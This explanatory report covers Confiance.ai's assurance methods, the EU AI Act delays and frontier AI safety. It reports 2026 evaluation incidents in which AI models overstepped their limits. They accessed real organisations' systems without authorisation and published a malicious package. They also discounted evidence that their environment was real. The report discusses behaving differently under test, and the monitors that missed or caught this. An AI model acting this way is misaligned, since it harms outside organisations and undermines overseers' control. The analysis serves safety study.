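The AI Act requires makers of high-risk systems to manage risks, control the quality of their data and show that their systems are accurate and robust. Confiance.ai's methods produce evidence on many of these points, so the law could give companies a strong reason to use them. But the requirements do not apply yet, because the EU postponed them in an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026).

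Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives the new start dates for the obligations as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products. The delay was partly meant to give companies the necessary standards before then. A manufacturer that adopts the programme's method now therefore has to guess how well it will match the final standards.

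The Act's direct effect is also weakest in the industries for which the programme did much of its work. Under Article 2 of the Act, as adopted in 2024, most of the high-risk requirements do not apply directly to aircraft and road vehicles, but the EU has to take those requirements into account when it writes further rules under its aviation and vehicle laws. The Act does not cover AI that serves only military, defence or national security purposes.

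These provisions cover a large part of the business of Airbus, Naval Group, Renault, Safran, Thales and Valeo. In those markets, demand for the method will depend mainly on sector authorities such as EASA, standards such as ED-324, and the requirements in customers' contracts. The Act more directly affects some other industrial systems, such as AI that performs a safety function in a water or electricity network.

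## How far can its approach address the risks of frontier AI?

Confiance.ai's approach can reduce the damage a frontier model can do, because engineers can limit what a component can access even if they don't understand how it works. It can also make developers write down why they think a model is safe, so others can look for weak points in the argument. It is much less useful for showing that the model itself will act as its developers intend.

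### Four assumptions behind the method

The method suits a component like Renault's weld inspector because engineers can specify the component's task and limit its operating conditions. They can also assume that its failures come from error or disturbance, and that its behaviour in tests predicts its behaviour in use. These assumptions are much harder to make about a general-purpose agent, a frontier model that plans and takes a series of actions using tools such as a web browser.

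An agent's task is harder to specify than a weld inspection. Nobody can define a defective weld exactly in terms of pixels, but the inspector has only three possible answers, and an expert can say which one was right. An agent's user typically writes a sentence or two and leaves most of the limits unsaid. Someone who asks an agent to free up space on a server may not think to add that it must keep the backups. Engineers can sometimes make such a job manageable by dividing it. For *Generative AI for trustworthy systems*, Bosch, Kazman and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 senior practitioners. One was a consultant on underwater vehicles whose customer wanted autonomous operation at the press of one button. The consultant described this as a project to break down into 250 testable parts. Dividing the job this way is feasible for a vehicle with a known mission, but much harder for a product that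 customers buy because they can ask it for anything.

Operating conditions are also easier to limit in a factory, where engineers can check whether a weld photo falls within the stated range of brightness and rotation. An agent changes its own conditions as it works, since every page it opens adds input that nobody has reviewed. Inria's *Agentic AI* adds that an agent's long-term memory can make it hard to reconstruct the past context that influenced a result. Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems*, still want agents to have an operational design domain, a way to detect when they have left it, and a safe fallback. The domain is more practical to define in terms of permissions, because engineers can decide whether an agent has a web connection and which accounts it may use, even though they can't foresee the content of every web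 page.

When the weld inspector fails, it misreads a photo and, at worst, attaches the wrong label. Al-Refai and colleagues point out that an agent's errors can accumulate and that some of its actions are irreversible. If each step has a 99% chance of being right and nothing corrects the mistakes, an agent will complete a 100-step task correctly only 37% of the time. An agent may also be misaligned without making such mistakes. Disturbing its inputs may not reveal this, because it may pursue the wrong goal consistently.

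Tests predict the weld inspector's behaviour fairly well because a network with fixed weights gives the same label to the same pixels, in the laboratory or on the production line. The test photos may be unrepresentative, but the network cannot tell a test from real work and adjust its answers. An agent can act differently if the instructions, file names or messages it reads suggest a test. The model may also change after testing. Renault can decide when to retrain its own network, but a company that rents a model from a supplier may have no such control, and Inria (2026) warns that silent updates can invalidate explanations that used to be accurate.

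### The incidents of 2026

Real incidents show where these differences matter. In July 2026, the American company Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during tests. In September, it added a fourth incident and published a fuller analysis, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*.

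The same outside partner had built all the exercises. In each one, the model had to retrieve hidden information from a fictional target. It was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. The runs lasted about 10 to 34 hours. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software repository, and 15 systems installed it.

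Checking the operating conditions would have addressed the configuration error. The stated condition was that the model had no internet access, which a technician can test by trying to reach an outside address before each run. Anthropic believes that the incidents would not have occurred if the test environments had been isolated as intended. The exercises were also incompletely specified, because none of the prompts identified which systems the model was allowed to attack.

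Neither fault explains why the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. In July the company described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models often called the internet a simulation in their written reasoning. It later concluded that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said.

In part of the new analysis, researchers restarted Mythos 5 from a point in the record and edited the evidence it saw. Clearer signs of a real environment made the model more likely to mention possible harm, but they didn't meaningfully change its actions until the evidence was unambiguous, when it stopped. Yet when the researchers showed separate copies of the model the same results one at a time, without the earlier history, the copies were much more likely to identify a real system. Mythos 5 could therefore read the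 evidence correctly. Anthropic describes the fault as biased reasoning, and the willingness to continue a task despite possible harm as recklessness.

The programme's robustness tests reward stable answers, so they are a poor way to find faults like that of Mythos 5, which kept acting in the same way when the evidence changed.

The failure of another model, Claude Opus 4.7, was closer to an ordinary specification problem. It recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it was part of the exercise. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model attacked significantly less often. Anthropic found no sign in any of the incidents that a model had a goal beyond its assigned task or tried to evade oversight. The incidents are evidence of models pursuing a task past the limits their developers intended, which is a less extreme failure than pursuing a secret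 aim.

Testing before release had not revealed misalignment this severe to the company. Its researchers later built a simulated version of the Mythos 5 exercise, in which that model took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs. The newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in 31% and 33%. An automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour, so these figures are a poor guide to how often it occurs in normal use. In every harmful run, the model's reasoning correctly described the situation as fake in some way, so the test can't establish what the model would have done if it had taken the situation to be real.

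Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate incident at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet. The testers had deliberately given the model internet access, so better isolation would not have prevented the incident. They would have needed to limit what it could reach and do online.

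Most of this analysis comes from the company that made the models. Anthropic has signed an agreement for METR, an independent evaluator, to investigate the four incidents with access to transcripts and staff.

### Safety cases for frontier models

Engineers are already applying methods from critical systems to frontier AI. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2024), Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, specialists in the assurance of critical systems, brought lessons from systems such as aircraft flight control to a British government conference on frontier AI safety. Robert Stroud, of the safety consultancy Adelard, covered both nuclear and AI safety cases in a 2026 talk, *Assurance Cases Past, Present and Future*.

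Hazard analysis also applies to frontier AI. Al-Refai and colleagues draw on a branch of it from the car industry, "safety of the intended functionality", which looks for hazards that arise even when no component has broken, such as a gap in the specification. Safety engineers' analysis can therefore already include an agent that does what it was told and causes harm. Al-Refai and colleagues hope the field will develop graded certification like that of aviation.

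*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) works through part of an argument that deploying a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. The argument rests on two claims, that the model would not make attackers more effective at conventional attacks, even without safeguards, and that it poses no risk of novel attacks. The paper then uses Assurance 2.0, a method for building and challenging safety cases, to assess how confident anyone could be in the conclusion.

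They examined a fragment with seven parts, all of which have to be true. If the doubts about the parts are independent, the confidence in the whole is the product of the confidence in each. To be 95% confident overall, an engineer needs confidence of 0.95^(1/7), or about 99.3%, in every part. Another method adds up the doubts and leads to the same figure, because dividing the permitted 5% among seven parts allows about 0.7% each. With 95% confidence in each part, overall confidence would be only 70%. A complete safety case has many more parts, and with 50 of them, each would need about 99.9%.

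A developer could do better by supporting one claim with several different arguments. Two arguments that each have a 10% chance of being wrong have only a 1% chance of both being wrong if they fail independently. Independence is hard to achieve, as the experiment with 27 versions of one program showed. Two arguments that rely on the same company's tests may well fail together.

It is also unclear where the probabilities should come from. Barrett and colleagues used language models in place of human experts in a version of the Delphi method, a structured way of collecting expert estimates. This makes the estimates easier to reproduce, but the models may share blind spots. Barrett and colleagues found it challenging to put numbers on confidence, though they thought the attempt improved the safety case. They recommend that people outside the company help search for "defeaters", doubts that could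 undermine the argument. An outsider who asked how the team knew that Claude had no internet access might have found the configuration error.

Frontier developers also have no equivalent of DO-178C, so they have to decide for themselves how much work is enough.

Barrett and colleagues examined an "inability" argument, which is an argument that a model cannot cause the harm in question. The incidents rule out such an argument for Claude Mythos 5, because it broke into a real system. Its developer has to argue either that other measures control the model or that the model can be trusted not to use its abilities harmfully.

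The evidence for trusting the model is weak. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) concludes that, because testing has limits, engineers must thoroughly understand how critical components work inside. Nobody understands a frontier model that thoroughly. Anthropic could read Mythos 5's written reasoning and analyse its internal activity, but the reasoning was a poor guide to its behaviour. The internal analysis only "weakly suggested" that some of the model's statements were inconsistent with its internal state or overconfident relative to it.

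### Limiting what an untrusted model can do

Many safety engineers would reply that a system can be safe even if one of its components is not trustworthy. In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (2025), Bloomfield and Rushby observe that as systems contain more AI, attention tends to shift from the "safe use of AI" to "safe AI", and argue that the opposite is needed. Renault's design, which leaves the doubtful photos to an operator, follows the same principle.

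Bosch and colleagues found that containment is one of four ways organisations establish trust in generative AI. They also describe security designs that treat the model as inherently untrusted and build the protection around it. They hypothesise from their interviews that an organisation should give AI only as much authority as its assurance, oversight and other safeguards can support, but they have not yet tested this on a larger sample.

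Limits work best when ordinary software can enforce them. For example, engineers can precisely specify a rule that blocks all outside connections and test it without understanding the model's reasoning. They still need evidence that the limit works, as the configuration error in Anthropic's tests shows.

A guard that has to judge what an action means is much harder to build. It may need to know, for example, whether a computer belongs to the exercise or to a stranger. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) explain in *Models are Central to AI Assurance* that any interactive system needs a model of its world to decide what to do. They argue that nobody can assure the accuracy of that model if machine learning builds it from what the system perceives. A guard that uses machine learning has the same weakness.

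Anthropic tested several guards on the records of the three incidents it had analysed in depth. One monitor, which reads a model's reasoning after the event, missed the Mythos 5 case because it treated the environment as simulated, based on that reasoning. A classifier that checks each proposed action would have blocked two of the three incidents. Stricter cybersecurity classifiers would have blocked all three, but they stop so much offensive security work that the company doesn't use them in these tests. New monitors that detect attempts to leave a test environment caught the behaviour reliably. Because they are new, their success on known cases is only limited evidence of how well they would catch others.

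The more freedom an agent needs, the less containment can replace trust. An agent that can only read flight records and draft answers has few ways to cause harm directly. If it is also allowed to spend money, change software and write to strangers, it can do serious damage without breaking any access rule. Its judgement then matters, and outside limits can make up for bad judgement only by making the agent less useful.

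### Should present industrial harms come first?

One could accept all this and still prefer to spend the money on weld inspection. A faulty vehicle can injure someone today, engineers know how to measure inspection errors, and an improvement can help every factory with the same problem. The return on alignment research is much less certain.

France's Conseil de l'IA et du numérique, an advisory council, takes a similar view of cybersecurity. It says organisations urgently need to comply with existing requirements and apply basic measures such as regular updates and strict access controls. It also warns against doing without human expertise entirely, because AI creates vulnerabilities that other AI systems may not detect in time.

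This is a good argument for a manufacturer, which can improve its own inspections but has little influence over how anyone trains a frontier model. It is a weaker reason for a government to put off work on frontier AI, because the incidents of 2026 have already harmed real organisations. Some of the spending would also serve both purposes, since strict access controls restrict a misbehaving agent as well as a human intruder. However, the two aims do compete for specialists' time.

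### How France has responded

France has extended the industrial method to generative AI and set up a separate institute for AI evaluation and security. The extension to generative AI is a 48-month project called "Trust in AI Systems" (CSIA), which IRT SystemX launched in June 2026. SystemX's *Industrial and responsible AI* (2026) lists six industrial partners, four of which (Naval Group, Safran, Sopra Steria and Thales) also founded Confiance.ai. The partners intend to add to the tools that the European Trustworthy AI Association maintains and to adapt the method to the AI Act. The new tools will include ways to state a system's intended purpose in technical terms.

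The project will test its methods on about ten cases. One is a chatbot that answers questions about historical flight data. Another will help air traffic controllers allocate runways and sequence flights, and a third will use reinforcement learning to propose routes for ships.

The chatbot is a sensible first step because engineers can check many of its answers against the records. It avoids most of the difficulties of a general-purpose agent for the same reason, and because its subject is narrow and a person decides what to do with the answer. The shipping case may come closer to the alignment problem, since a system that learns by trial and error can find ways to score well that its designers did not intend. But it too is meant to support a human decision. None of the three cases involves an agent with broad permission to act on its own.

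The National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security, INESIA, has a wider remit. It opened on 31 January 2025 under the General Secretariat for Defence and National Security, according to Indiplomacy. Its four members are the cybersecurity agency ANSSI, Inria, the government's digital regulation experts at PEReN, and LNE, the national metrology laboratory (LNE, 2025). Inria helped found Confiance.ai and an LNE researcher contributed to it, so INESIA can draw on people who know the industrial method, though these links aren't evidence that INESIA uses it.

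Two of Confiance.ai's members have begun their own work on these problems. In October 2026 ANSSI published *Sécuriser un système IA agentique*, a short guide for cybersecurity professionals on securing AI agents. That month Inria launched a research programme on evaluating the safety and reliability of AI systems, with a budget of 13.5 million euros, according to LaLIST's *Lancement du programme Évaluation de l’IA* (2026). The programme's budget is less than a third of Confiance.ai's.

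INESIA published its first work on 7 December 2026. Boursorama's *La France avance ses pions dans la sécurité de l'IA* (2026) presented it as part of France's attempt to gain influence in AI safety despite being far behind the United States and China in building models. Because of this lag, the institute depends on access to other countries' models. In September, *Washington refuse qu'Anthropic et OpenAI soumettent leurs derniers modèles d'IA à une évaluation indépendante* (Saillofest, 2026) reported that the US government was refusing to let Anthropic and OpenAI submit their latest models for independent evaluation. A French evaluator can still test an American model once it is on public sale, but its findings then come too late to influence the decision to release it.
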